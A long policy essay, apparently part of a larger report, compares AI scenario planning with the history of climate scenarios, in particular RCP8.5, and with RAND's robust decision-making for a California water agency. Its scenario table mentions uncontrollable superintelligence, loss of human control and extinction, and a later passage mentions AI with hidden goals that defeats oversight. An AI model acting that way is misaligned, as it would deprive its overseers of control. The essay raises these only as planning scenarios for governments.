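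The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition into 30 possible worlds. They chose five, mostly extreme ones, because governments tend to neglect the hardest cases. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at most or all cognitive tasks. The OECD includes superintelligence only as a speculative variant of its fastest scenario.

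| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Example of a "necessary bet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Remove rules that slow adoption |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but not at all of them | Critical systems fail, or people gradually lose control of decisions | Agree international limits on automation |
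| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between the powers that control them | Coordinate their use across countries |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Prevent a monopoly |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Gain the ability to stop anyone from building one |

The group that discussed the stall was not reassured by it, because its members thought the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without new breakthroughs. Politics also influenced the discussion. The group that imagined an American company in control of the only superintelligence debated what good it might do, while the group that imagined Chinese control identified no benefits.

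The report mainly concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios and start immediately on preparations for the most challenging ones, including superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence in that time would make it irresponsible to have no plans. A chance that small is enough to justify emergency planning, but not an enforceable worldwide ban, whose cost the report doesn't estimate.

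The report divides policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in several or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which address the worst outcomes of a single scenario. The first group includes stronger defences against cyberattacks and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would usually carry out the no-regrets actions and only prepare the bets, but according to the report, they may need to implement both as soon as possible. They can't implement every bet, because some conflict. For example, removing rules to speed up adoption suits the stall, while international limits on automation suit the Precarious Precipice. A government could pass the first and draft the second, but it would need a trigger for switching between them. Participants called for international monitoring with "concrete metrics and response triggers", but the report doesn't set any trigger levels.

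The Canadian scenarios are also becoming outdated, and the report has already updated one of them. One table still describes the stall scenario as AI "similar to 2025", but the full scenario starts from 2026. The report also calls a stall unlikely and keeps it as a lower bound, which gives planners more information than the OECD's equal treatment of its four scenarios. The Precarious Precipice scenario has not been updated. It describes AI completing coding and engineering tasks of several hours or days in 2030, and the 12-hour result of February 2026 already fits that description.

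Government foresight units, which help officials think about long-term change, contributed to both exercises. The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit drafted its paper, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's unit, led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs had earlier headed strategic foresight at the OECD. The two sets of trajectories look similar, both ranging from a stall to rapid acceleration, but these connections make the similarity weak evidence that either range is right.

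## Climate scenarios without probabilities, 2000 to 2026

Climate researchers have published unweighted ranges for much longer than AI analysts have, so their experience shows how people use such ranges. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, a special report from 2000, set out 40 paths for greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. Six modelling groups produced them from four families of storylines about population, wealth and technology. None included new policies to limit climate change.

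The authors did not name a most likely scenario. They asked users to draw on more than one family of scenarios and warned them not to construct a "best-estimate" scenario from the set. They knew from reactions to the drafts that individuals and interest groups had their own views about which scenarios were probable or desirable.

### Schneider's objection

In 2001 the IPCC ran the scenarios through climate models and reported that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people had to assess how likely warming was before they could combat it. A range alone could mislead, because a reader might take 5.8°C for a serious prospect or a remote one.

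Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. There is a good case for this for emissions, because they depend on how many children people have, what they invent and what they tax, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often each path occurs.

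The case for omitting probabilities is weaker for the climate's response to emissions, which scientists can constrain with measurements and physical theory. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs one height, which depends on both emissions and the climate's response. If the scenarios include no probabilities for emissions, the engineer has to find them elsewhere.

### Thirty-five scenarios with equal odds

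Within weeks, some researchers had assigned probabilities to the scenarios. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), noted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was most likely and "therefore" assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely.

They then assigned probability distributions to four uncertain features of the climate system. They divided the most important one, how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, into 25 equally probable slices, and the other three (the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles, and the mixing of heat into the ocean) into five slices each. Combining every slice with each of the 35 scenarios took 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 35 = 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They used the share of runs that ended at a given temperature as its probability. Ninety percent of the distribution fell between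 1.7 and 4.9°C, and the chance of exceeding the IPCC's upper figure of 5.8°C was 0.6 percent.

The conclusion after "therefore" doesn't follow, because some scenarios may be far less likely than others even if experts can't say which is most likely. The IPCC had also called its scenario groups "equally sound", a judgement about their quality that is easy to read as meaning they are equally likely.

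As with the AI scenarios, the probabilities produced by equal weighting depend on how the set is divided up. The IPCC selected one representative scenario from each of its four families, then added two more from the family called A1. Weighting the first four equally gives an A1 world a 25 percent chance, while weighting all six equally gives it a 50 percent chance. The IPCC had warned that how often a result appeared among its scenarios did not represent how likely it was.

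The equal weighting of scenarios was an important part of the calculation, because uncertainty about emissions widened the range of warming about as much as uncertainty about the climate's sensitivity did. Wigley and Raper tried two different distributions for sensitivity and found that the choice hardly mattered, but they did not run the same check with unequal weights on the scenarios. They conceded that the assumption of equal weights needed more investigation. One reason they gave to doubt it was that countries would probably act against ozone pollution to protect public health, which would reduce warming in some of the highest scenarios.

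Still, they published their weights, so anyone who thought the highest scenarios unlikely could give them less weight and repeat the calculation. Most people who later assigned probabilities to the scenarios did so less openly.

### How a very high scenario became "business as usual"

By the late 2000s the scenarios were out of date, and climate modellers needed replacements by 2010 to contribute to the IPCC's next assessment. As a stopgap, researchers gave them four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, ranging from RCP2.6 to RCP8.5. The number in each name is the extra heat trapped in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre.

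Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that the developers of RCP8.5 intended it as a very high case and attached no likelihood to it. It was at about the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, so roughly nine in ten of those scenarios projected less trapped heat.

Part of the trouble was that RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that came from a model run with no climate policy, so a researcher who wanted to show a world without policy had one obvious choice. The designers had warned against using it as the reference case for the other three, because each scenario used different assumptions about population and technology. A fuller set with several no-policy scenarios came out in 2017, about five years late.

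The paper describing RCP8.5 called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning a high one among many business-as-usual scenarios. Hundreds of later papers kept "business as usual" and dropped the qualification. Keywan Riahi, the paper's lead author, told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. RCP8.5 was also popular because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, which makes the scenario useful in experiments regardless of how likely it is.

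The developers had, however, published the percentile. A percentile among published scenarios is not a probability (it has the same flaw as equal weighting), but it was enough to show that RCP8.5 was unusual. Many readers missed it, so the lack of probabilities was not the only problem. Readers might also have missed a probability in a technical paper unless it appeared in the scenario's name.

The label was still in use a decade later. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems* (2020), a paper on coral reefs, describes RCP8.5 as the business-as-usual case. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors* (2021), a South Korean study, predicts what policy intervention would achieve by comparing damage under RCP8.5, which it treats as the result of continuing current emissions, with damage under RCP4.5. The two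 scenarios differ by 2°C of warming. The benefit of intervening would have looked smaller if the study had used a more typical no-policy scenario instead of RCP8.5.

### What coastal planners chose

Planners may read a range differently than researchers do. The best evidence comes from a survey of 253 coastal practitioners in 49 countries, which Hirschfeld and colleagues published in 2023. Only 72 percent used projections of sea-level rise. Among the places whose answers the researchers could compare, 53 percent planned with a single projection, and 13 percent considered a low-probability, high-end outcome.

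So about half of these planners had reduced the range to a single projection. That fits middle-case planning but doesn't prove it, because a single projection can also be a high one. It also doesn't prove that planners chose one projection because the scenarios lacked probabilities. A single number is easier to put into a building code, so a planner might want one even if the experts had described the odds well.

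In 2017 New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment deliberately chose a single high scenario of sea-level rise for some planning decisions. It advised councils that new coastal subdivisions and major new infrastructure should avoid any hazard expected over more than 100 years under that scenario, which used the upper part of the projections for RCP8.5. For redevelopment in places where people already lived, it advised councils to assess the risk across a range of scenarios and plan to adapt in stages.

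This division makes sense because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a council keeps houses off an empty field and the sea rises slowly, the owner loses the profit from developing the field. If the council allows the houses and the sea rises quickly, hundreds of families may have to move. On undeveloped land, planning for the high case can be reasonable even if it is improbable. Drawing the same line through an existing town would cause large, immediate losses for people who can't easily avoid them. Whether RCP8.5 was the right scenario depended on the decision, which is also why the argument about its likelihood was so hard to settle.

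### The argument over RCP8.5

In a 2020 critique in *Nature*, Hausfather and Glen Peters, of the Norwegian research centre CICERO, urged people to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". Hausfather, Peters and Forster restate the reasons in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026). RCP8.5 required annual carbon dioxide emissions to triple by 2100 and coal use to rise about five-fold, but clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

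Some specialists in planning under deep uncertainty objected to the proposed remedy. Judy Lawrence, of Victoria University of Wellington, and colleagues at RAND and Deltares, a Dutch water research institute, replied in a 2020 paper on climate risk assessment, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*. A flood defence fails when the water reaches a certain height, which could result from high emissions or from moderate emissions combined with unexpectedly fast melting in Antarctica. A planner who discards high water levels because high emissions are unlikely could miss the second possibility.

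Also in 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5. They calculated that its total carbon dioxide emissions for 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of actual emissions. They also considered it the best match up to mid-century under the policies that governments had adopted or announced. Total emissions are a sensible measure because warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated.

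But the next-closest pathway over those 15 years was RCP2.6, the lowest of the four, which was about 7 percent too low. Because the most severe and the mildest pathways both came that close, the comparison is weak evidence about which one the world will follow to 2100. Schwalm and colleagues had a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study risks in the next few decades, but their figures did not support the coal boom that the pathway depends on later in the century.

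Several researchers did estimate probabilities. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance if there were no climate policy. He also cites a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 at 35 percent. More recently, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) put the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, at well below 1 percent. These estimates are of slightly different things, but they still differ greatly.

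Estimates that far apart would still have corrected the label, since even the 35 percent estimate left a 65 percent chance of ending up below RCP8.5. They would have been much less useful to a council considering a sea wall that was worth building only if the chance of such high emissions was above 10 percent, because the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC still attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but it noted that recent developments in energy had led researchers to think emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 were unlikely. RCP8.5 had by then been in use for about ten years.

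### Retiring the scenario

Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven scenarios for the climate models that will inform the next IPCC assessment. They left out emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, which they judged to "have become implausible" because of recent emissions, the falling cost of renewable energy and the emergence of climate policy. Their High scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies and that clean energy spreads more slowly.

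Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario set | Highest scenario | Warming by 2100 since 1850–1900 | 5–95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A1FI | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| Early 2010s | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| Late 2010s | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| 2026 | High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

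The top of the range barely moved for two decades, then fell by more than a degree. Progress on emissions explains only part of that fall. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new Medium scenario, which freezes policies as they stood in 2025, with the old scenarios that had no climate policy. Those old scenarios reached about 3.5°C on average, roughly 0.7°C more than Medium. Measuring from RCP8.5 instead would make the improvement look a degree larger, at 1.7°C, because it treats an extreme case as the expected one.

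RCP8.5 was a defensible extreme when its developers wrote it, and it became less plausible as the world changed. Around 2010, many researchers thought existing policies were leading to about 4°C of warming, according to Skeptical Science, a website about climate science and common misconceptions.

The mislabelling was politically damaging. President Trump responded to the retirement of RCP8.5 by announcing that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The scenario's developers had never offered it as a prediction, but this was hard to explain to the public after years of papers calling it business as usual.

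Planners who used RCP8.5 shouldn't simply discard their work, because lower emissions don't rule out severe warming. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Hausfather and colleagues add that by 2150 the High scenario reaches roughly the warming once associated with RCP8.5. For a New Zealand subdivision with a planning horizon of more than a century, the change of scenario may mean that water reaches the same level later.

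The new set still has no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that estimating them requires subjective choices on which researchers disagree. But they define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, which gives users a rough ranking. They also warn users not to treat Medium as the most likely case.

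That warning may not be enough. The middle scenario now has a plain name and a link to current policy, so it could easily become the next "business as usual". In September 2026 a *New York Times* article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the new scenarios as "forecasts". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that the word was wrong and that the misuse of RCP8.5 had grown because nobody corrected such mistakes early. He is a long-standing critic of how researchers use these scenarios, and he was right about the word. If Hausfather, who was among those who did most to correct the misuse of RCP8.5, can make this mistake, a busy official is even more likely to.

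### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate scenarios run to 2100, while the British and OECD scenarios for AI run to 2030. The shorter period makes the AI scenarios easier to check, since people can compare them with what has happened by 2030, but it also leaves much less time to correct a misreading. Climate researchers release a new set of scenarios every six or seven years and took about 15 years to drop RCP8.5, which is longer than the entire period the AI scenarios cover.

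Much of the difference between the High, Medium and Low climate scenarios comes from government decisions, so assigning probabilities to the scenarios means predicting the choices of the people who will read them. This is a strong reason to omit probabilities, but it applies less well to AI capability, where much of the disagreement is technical. New measurements can help answer whether larger models will keep improving. Omitting probabilities is easier to defend for the parts of AI scenarios that depend on people's choices, such as how fast hospitals adopt AI or whether governments agree on safety standards.

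AI planners also lack a shared model, so they lack probabilities for nearly all of the problem. Climate planners lack them only for the emissions scenarios, and once they pick one, they can use physics to estimate probabilities for the rest. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather puts warming in 2100 at 2.9°C, with a 5–95 percent range of 2.2 to 3.9°C and about a 3 percent chance of reaching 4°C. He got these figures from 841 versions of one model, each consistent with past warming. Nobody can do the same for AI, because experts have no agreed way to estimate capability from spending on chips and research, or employment from capability.

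With a shared model, readers can also compare old and new ranges, as in the table above. The British scenarios score capability from 1 to 5, while the OECD's measure it in hours of work, and there is no accepted way to convert between the two.

Officials would be mistaken to assume from the history of RCP8.5 that the most extreme AI scenario in a set is an exaggeration. The highest climate scenario failed because coal use and energy prices diverged from it. In the OECD's set of AI scenarios, the lowest one failed, because AI systems passed the stall scenario's level for 2030 before the paper came out.

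The way people misread climate scenarios is more likely to recur with AI scenarios, because it doesn't depend on physics or time horizons. RCP8.5 became the standard picture of a world without climate policy partly because the set offered no other. Britain's 2026 AI set has a similar gap, because the only scenario with the highest capability score, Take-Off, also has poor security. Departments studying extremely capable AI will naturally use Take-Off, and after a few years of briefings, officials could come to see hidden goals and failed oversight as the usual result of very capable AI. Some experts do expect that result, but a second scenario with the same capability and better security would remind officials that it is only one possibility.

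## Robust decision-making in a Californian water agency

About half of the coastal planners in the 2023 survey had reduced a range of sea-level projections to a single one. Robust decision-making is a method for planning with the whole range. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and use them to improve the plan. They consider probabilities only at the end, if at all, to work out how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

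The best-documented application began in 2006 at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency (IEUA), which treats wastewater and sells imported water wholesale in the dry region east of Los Angeles. Robert Lempert, David Groves and colleagues at RAND did the analysis. According to Lempert, the agency served 800,000 people and might gain another 300,000 by 2025. Groundwater supplied 56 percent of its water, imports 32 percent and recycling 1 percent. Its 2005 plan would raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycling more than sixfold over 20 years. The agency was confident that the plan would work under historical climate conditions but had not tested it against climate change.

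### From one plan to nine

Lempert (2016) divides the method into decision structuring, case generation, vulnerability analysis, trade-off analysis and the design of new strategies. Analysts can repeat these steps several times, because each new strategy also needs testing.

Structuring the decision means agreeing on what the agency can't control, what it can do, how to score the results, and which model connects them. RAND's researchers did this with the agency's managers in a series of workshops. According to Uncertain Futures, a website that summarises planning studies, they chose eight uncertainties, including future rainfall, the growth of the recycling programme and the share of rain that soaks into the groundwater basin. They scored results by the total cost to 2040 of supplying water and covering any shortages, with later costs discounted. The team priced a shortage at about 2.5 times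 the current cost of imports, since the agency would have to buy extra water during a drought.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) defines failure as a cost above $3.75 billion, about 20 percent more than the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held.

The team generated the cases with a simulation that tracks water month by month as it enters the basin, reaches customers and drains away. In projections from 21 climate models, summers would be 0.1 to 2°C warmer by 2030, and winter rain and snow could rise by about 10 percent or, more probably, fall by up to 20 percent. The team needed weather sequences as well as these averages, because a water system runs short during a particular string of dry years. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management* (Groves, Yates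 and Tebaldi, 2008) describes how to turn such trends into many sequences of local daily weather that keep the statistical patterns of the region's past.

The main comparison used 200 futures, all with declining precipitation. The 2005 plan, followed without changes, exceeded the cost limit in nearly 120 of them. In one of these, the total cost was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

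For the vulnerability analysis, an algorithm searched the 200 results for what the expensive futures had in common. It starts with every run and trims away, a thin slice at a time, the values of each assumption that seldom lead to failure. What remains is a small region where most runs fail, and a few conditions describe it. In this case there were three:

- precipitation falls a lot
- climate change cuts imported supplies more than expected
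- less rain soaks into the groundwater basin

High costs were likely only if all three conditions held at once. This finding is much more useful to a manager than a general warning about dry futures, because it shows what to watch and what to fix.

The team then tested eight alternatives to the original plan. Four added measures immediately and then stayed fixed. Under the other four, the agency would also monitor its reserve, the gap between available supply and demand. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would invest in more water efficiency and capture more storm water. Adding only this rule to the 2005 plan cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to 30.

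A later journal article on the study, *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010), singles out one promising strategy, in which the agency would immediately speed up its recycling programme and expand a scheme for banking water underground. It would add efficiency measures and storm-water capture only if its monitoring pointed to shortages. This strategy eliminated more than 80 percent of the high-cost outcomes, compared with 72 percent for the original plan with monitoring alone.

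Carrying out every improvement at once did even better. It eliminated almost all the failures and would probably have saved money too, because the agency expected many local sources to be cheaper than imports. But RAND acknowledges that such a programme might have used up too much staff time and political goodwill, neither of which appeared in the cost figures. The method therefore includes a trade-off step, in which managers use the simulated failure counts to decide how much trouble with their customers they would accept to avoid another ten failures.

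### What the agency did with the results

The agency's managers decided to expand and speed up their investments in recycled water and groundwater desalination beyond the 2005 plan, according to Stratus Consulting's *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* (2015). They did this without using probabilities, having rejected a version of the analysis that included them. In this case, an unweighted range did not lead to delay or to planning for the middle case.

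It is less clear how much the method contributed. According to the same case study, the additional analysis did not affect the agency's final decision, which is hard to reconcile with the expanded investments. Richard Atwater, the general manager at the time, could not tell whether support for the plan grew because of the results or because a respected outsider was leading the meetings. The agency found the regular stakeholder meetings most useful. Lempert would probably not see this as a failure, since he treats deliberation between experts and decision-makers as part of the method. But the agency was also an easy test, because measures that protect against drought were likely to save money as well, so managers had good reason to adopt them whatever they believed about the climate.

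The analysis also became less helpful as it grew. When the researchers widened it to more than 2,000 futures, they could no longer find a short list of threats. If a plan can fail for many unrelated reasons, there is no small set of signposts to monitor. The charts needed a consultant to explain them, and most water utilities could not do the computing. At the end of the study, the agency chose ordinary scenario planning for future plans, mainly because it was cheaper and easier.

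The Inland Empire Utilities Agency (IEUA) later worked with RAND again, on its 2016 water plan. RAND tested eight combinations of projects against 106 climate projections, as IEUA's *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) describes. All the projections showed the region getting hotter, but they differed on whether it would get wetter or drier. Four of the eight combinations met demand in more than 90 percent of the scenarios. The agency concluded that it should concentrate on recycled water, efficiency and supplementary supplies. It called recycled water its most climate-resilient source, because people produce wastewater even in a drought.

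The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which sells imported water to IEUA and 25 other agencies, has used robust decision-making more steadily. It tested its 2010 plan against many thousands of cases. Climate change alone, within the range considered, did not make the plan fail, but climate change combined with unexpectedly high demand or trouble with other supplies did. The largest threat was the loss of local water sources. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a later study, completed in early 2020, that tested the district's 2015 plan in the same way.

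### A worked example for AI

The same reasoning can be applied in a small table. Suppose a government must choose how to spend a five-year AI preparedness budget. The middle-case plan assumes fairly steady progress and pays for retraining and ordinary regulation. The take-off plan puts most of the money into emergency capacity and security. The hedge pays for a smaller retraining programme and a basic emergency team. The scores are invented and represent net benefits in millions of pounds.

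| Plan | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate | Average with equal weights | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-case plan | 80 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 75 |
| Hedge | 65 | 70 | 75 | 55 | 66.25 | 55 | 25 |
| Take-off plan | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 52.5 | 30 | 50 |

The last three columns correspond to three rules for choosing a plan. An official who maximises expected value, as in predict-then-act, picks the plan with the highest probability-weighted total. With equal weights, that is the hedge, though only by 1.25. Under the worst-case rule, the official picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is again the hedge, with 55.

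The regret rule is to pick the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If AI accelerates, the best available plan scores 80 and the middle-case plan scores 5, so the middle-case plan's regret is 75. The hedge's regrets in the four scenarios are 15, 20, 10 and 25. It is not the best plan in any scenario, but its score is always within 25 points of the best.

The hedge wins under all three rules, but its lead under equal weights depends on how the scenarios are divided. If the analysts split "continue" into two scenarios with the same scores, the middle-case plan would win by 69 to 68. The hedge would still win under the other two rules, because repeating a scenario changes neither the worst result nor the largest regret.

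An alternative is to leave the probability open and work out which beliefs would favour each plan. Let *p* be the chance that AI accelerates, and let the other three scenarios share the remaining probability equally. Averaged over those three, the plans score 85, 70 and 43.3. Their expected values are therefore:

- Middle-case plan: 85(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 85 − 80*p*
- Hedge: 70(1 − *p*) + 55*p* = 70 − 15*p*
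- Take-off plan: 43.3(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 43.3 + 36.7*p*

The middle-case plan and the hedge do equally well when 15 = 65*p*, or when *p* is about 23 percent. The hedge and the take-off plan do equally well when 26.7 = 51.7*p*, or when *p* is about 52 percent. The middle-case plan is therefore best for anyone who thinks acceleration is less than 23 percent likely, the hedge is best between 23 and 52 percent, and the take-off plan is best above that.

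These break-even points depend on how the remaining probability is divided. If all of it went to "continue", they would be 17 and 38 percent, because the middle-case plan has a smaller advantage there. If all of it went to "slow", the lower one would rise to 29 percent. An official should treat each point as a range extending a few percentage points either side.

It is easier to ask which belief would change the choice than to agree on a probability, because most disagreements about the probability don't affect the choice. Three officials who put the chance of acceleration at 30, 40 and 50 percent could argue for months without agreeing, but with these scores they would all choose the hedge. If a fourth official says 5 percent, the disagreement matters, and the group can focus on whether the chance is above or below roughly a quarter. New evidence is worth gathering only if it could change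 someone's view on that question.

This doesn't help when people's beliefs fall on both sides of a break-even point, for example at 15 and 30 percent. They can then look for a better plan, as RAND's researchers did for the water agency. Suppose the government keeps the middle-case plan but adds a trigger that moves money to emergency work when AI progress reaches an agreed level. Preparing for the switch lowers the score by 4 points in every scenario, but an early enough switch raises the score in acceleration to 40, so the four scores become 76, 86, 81 and 40. This plan has the highest expected value if the chance of acceleration is between about 10 and 42 percent, so both officials could support it. But if the trigger came too late to help, the plan would score only 1 in acceleration, which is worse than having no trigger.

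### The dispute with expected-utility reasoning

People who favour expected-utility reasoning, which means choosing the plan with the highest expected value, object that the worst-case and regret rules ignore information about probabilities. If acceleration had only a 1 percent chance, the middle-case plan would be worth £84 million on average and the hedge £70 million. Both rules would still favour the hedge, at an average cost of £14 million. Anyone who chooses the hedge is acting as if acceleration were at least 23 percent likely.

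The water study involves a similar judgement, because counting the futures in which a plan fails gives every simulated future the same weight. Uncertain Futures notes that this count is close to "Starr's domain criterion", which scores a plan's robustness by the share of possible futures in which it does well enough. The plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, but this does not mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing, because the researchers had included only futures with declining precipitation. Leaving out the wetter futures also hid the risk of spending too much. In another part of the analysis, a wet future with successful recycling left the agency with more water than it needed, after it had paid for unnecessary projects.

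Supporters of robust decision-making reasonably reply that the count is not the most important result. The three failure conditions depend much less than the count does on how many wet or dry futures the analysts included, and readers can assign their own probabilities to those conditions. Herman (2020) notes that traditional methods need both exact probabilities and a common scale for measuring outcomes. A break-even analysis avoids the first requirement, because it needs only a judgement about whether the probability is above or below a threshold. But it still needs a common scale, so someone had to decide how many pounds of retraining benefits would make up for a failure to contain a dangerous AI system.

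The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The break-even calculation is expected-utility reasoning in reverse, starting from the decision and working back to the belief that would justify it. A planner who has even rough odds should use them. If she thinks acceleration is between 1 and 5 percent likely, choosing the hedge because of its low regret would be a mistake. If her range runs from 10 to 60 percent, expected value can't determine the choice, and limiting the largest regret is a reasonable way to decide.

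Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that scores 0, 0, 10 and 110. Nobody wants it, since it achieves nothing if progress stalls or slows. But it raises the best score in acceleration to 110, so the hedge's largest regret rises from 25 to 55. The take-off plan's largest regret is still 50, so that plan now beats the hedge, although neither has changed. An interest group could use this to steer a decision by proposing an option it expects to lose.

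The choice of scenarios matters just as much. If the government leaves out acceleration, the middle-case plan has no regret. Expected value has this problem too, since leaving out a scenario amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Under expected value, however, adding an unwanted option never changes the order of the others. The government can address these problems by publishing the full table and repeating the calculation without doubtful options and scenarios. If the top-ranked plan changes, officials should use regret to see where each plan is weak rather than to make the final choice.

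### What AI planners would need

The most serious obstacle for AI is that nobody has a simulation of it comparable to those of river basins. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* notes that researchers have applied robust decision-making and related methods most often to water. Water suits these methods because it is conserved, so a model can account for every litre, and RAND's team could check its simulation against records from 1980 to 2003. The Metropolitan Water District had been developing its model for about 20 years before it tried the method, and one of its managers told Stratus Consulting that starting from scratch would have been very expensive.

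By contrast, the scores in the AI table are guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the hedge scored 30 in acceleration instead of 55, it would not be the best plan at any value of *p*. An official could be right about the odds and still choose badly because one score was wrong. Running thousands of simulations on such guesses would produce impressive charts but add no knowledge.

One reply is that analysts use the model to explore rather than predict, so they can build several that disagree and look for plans that work in all of them. This helps if the models cover the important possibilities, which is hard to know for a technology without precedent. A more convincing reply is that planners can often model their own institution without modelling AI. Suppose an unemployment fund has £10 billion in reserve, normally breaks even, and pays each claimant £8,000 a year. The reserve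 covers 1.25 million extra claimant-years, so it runs out if 250,000 additional people claim for five years, or if 625,000 claim for two. The ministry can work this out without a theory of AI, and it now has a failure condition and a signpost, the number of new claimants.

That calculation follows the same steps as the water study, though it leaves out the fall in contributions when people lose their jobs, which a real ministry would include. The water agency's experience also suggests that a simpler version may be enough, since Stratus Consulting concluded that utilities can follow the method's basic principles without extensive modelling.

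Nobody seems to have published a full robust decision-making analysis of an AI policy. Some analysts have proposed, but not yet run, simulations of how developers, regulators and users react to one another, which would test policies over tens of thousands of runs. Existing work uses parts of the method. In Britain's stress-testing grid, for example, officials judge whether a policy succeeds in each of five scenarios, but there is no simulation, no agreed cost limit and no systematic search for the conditions that cause failure. A department could add the last two without waiting for a model of AI, by deciding beforehand what would count as failure and then looking for what the failed cases have in common.

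## Experiments on how people decide when given a range

RAND ran an early test of whether the way uncertainty is presented to planners affects what they do about it. In a series of workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the researchers presented the same climate problem as ordinary scenarios, as probabilities, and as the conditions under which the agency's plan would fail. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) reports that scientists were still debating which kind of information helps decision-makers most.

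### Three versions of one water problem

The participants were agency managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. The ordinary scenarios differed in whether the climate would become slightly warmer and wetter or hotter and drier, and in whether the agency would meet its goals for recycling and groundwater. In the two wetter futures the agency never ran short. In the hotter, drier ones it ran short in 19 percent of years if it met its goals and in 42 percent if it missed them.

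For the probability version, the researchers combined their climate projections with planners' and local people's estimates of how likely the agency was to meet its goals. The third version presented the conditions behind most of the plan's failures. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert 2012) lists the three conditions from this first round of the analysis, which differ slightly from the later ones: precipitation falls by at least 10 percent, the agency's ability to capture it as groundwater drops by at least 3 percent, and the recycling programme misses its goals.

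Participants filled in questionnaires during the workshops. The slides *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) report the participants' ratings of two of the three versions.

| Statement | Ordinary scenarios | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The results are usable in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| The information helps improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
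| The approach is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The failure conditions also prompted people to discuss plans that adapt over time, while the ordinary scenarios mainly emphasised the goals the agency already had. But an official with ten minutes to brief a minister might reasonably choose the version that is easier to explain. The slides include no ratings for the probability version, so we can't tell from them whether probabilities would have helped more.

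Probabilities were useful later in the analysis, when the researchers weighed the cost of shortages against the cost of unnecessary investment. They found that extra water efficiency might be worth buying immediately if the three failure conditions had more than a 25 percent chance of occurring together. Their best estimate was 30 percent. Because this was so close to the threshold, none of the fixed plans looked robust, so the team designed plans that would add investments as evidence came in. Lempert argues that scenarios serve two tasks, defining a problem and choosing between options, and that probabilities may help with one more than the other.

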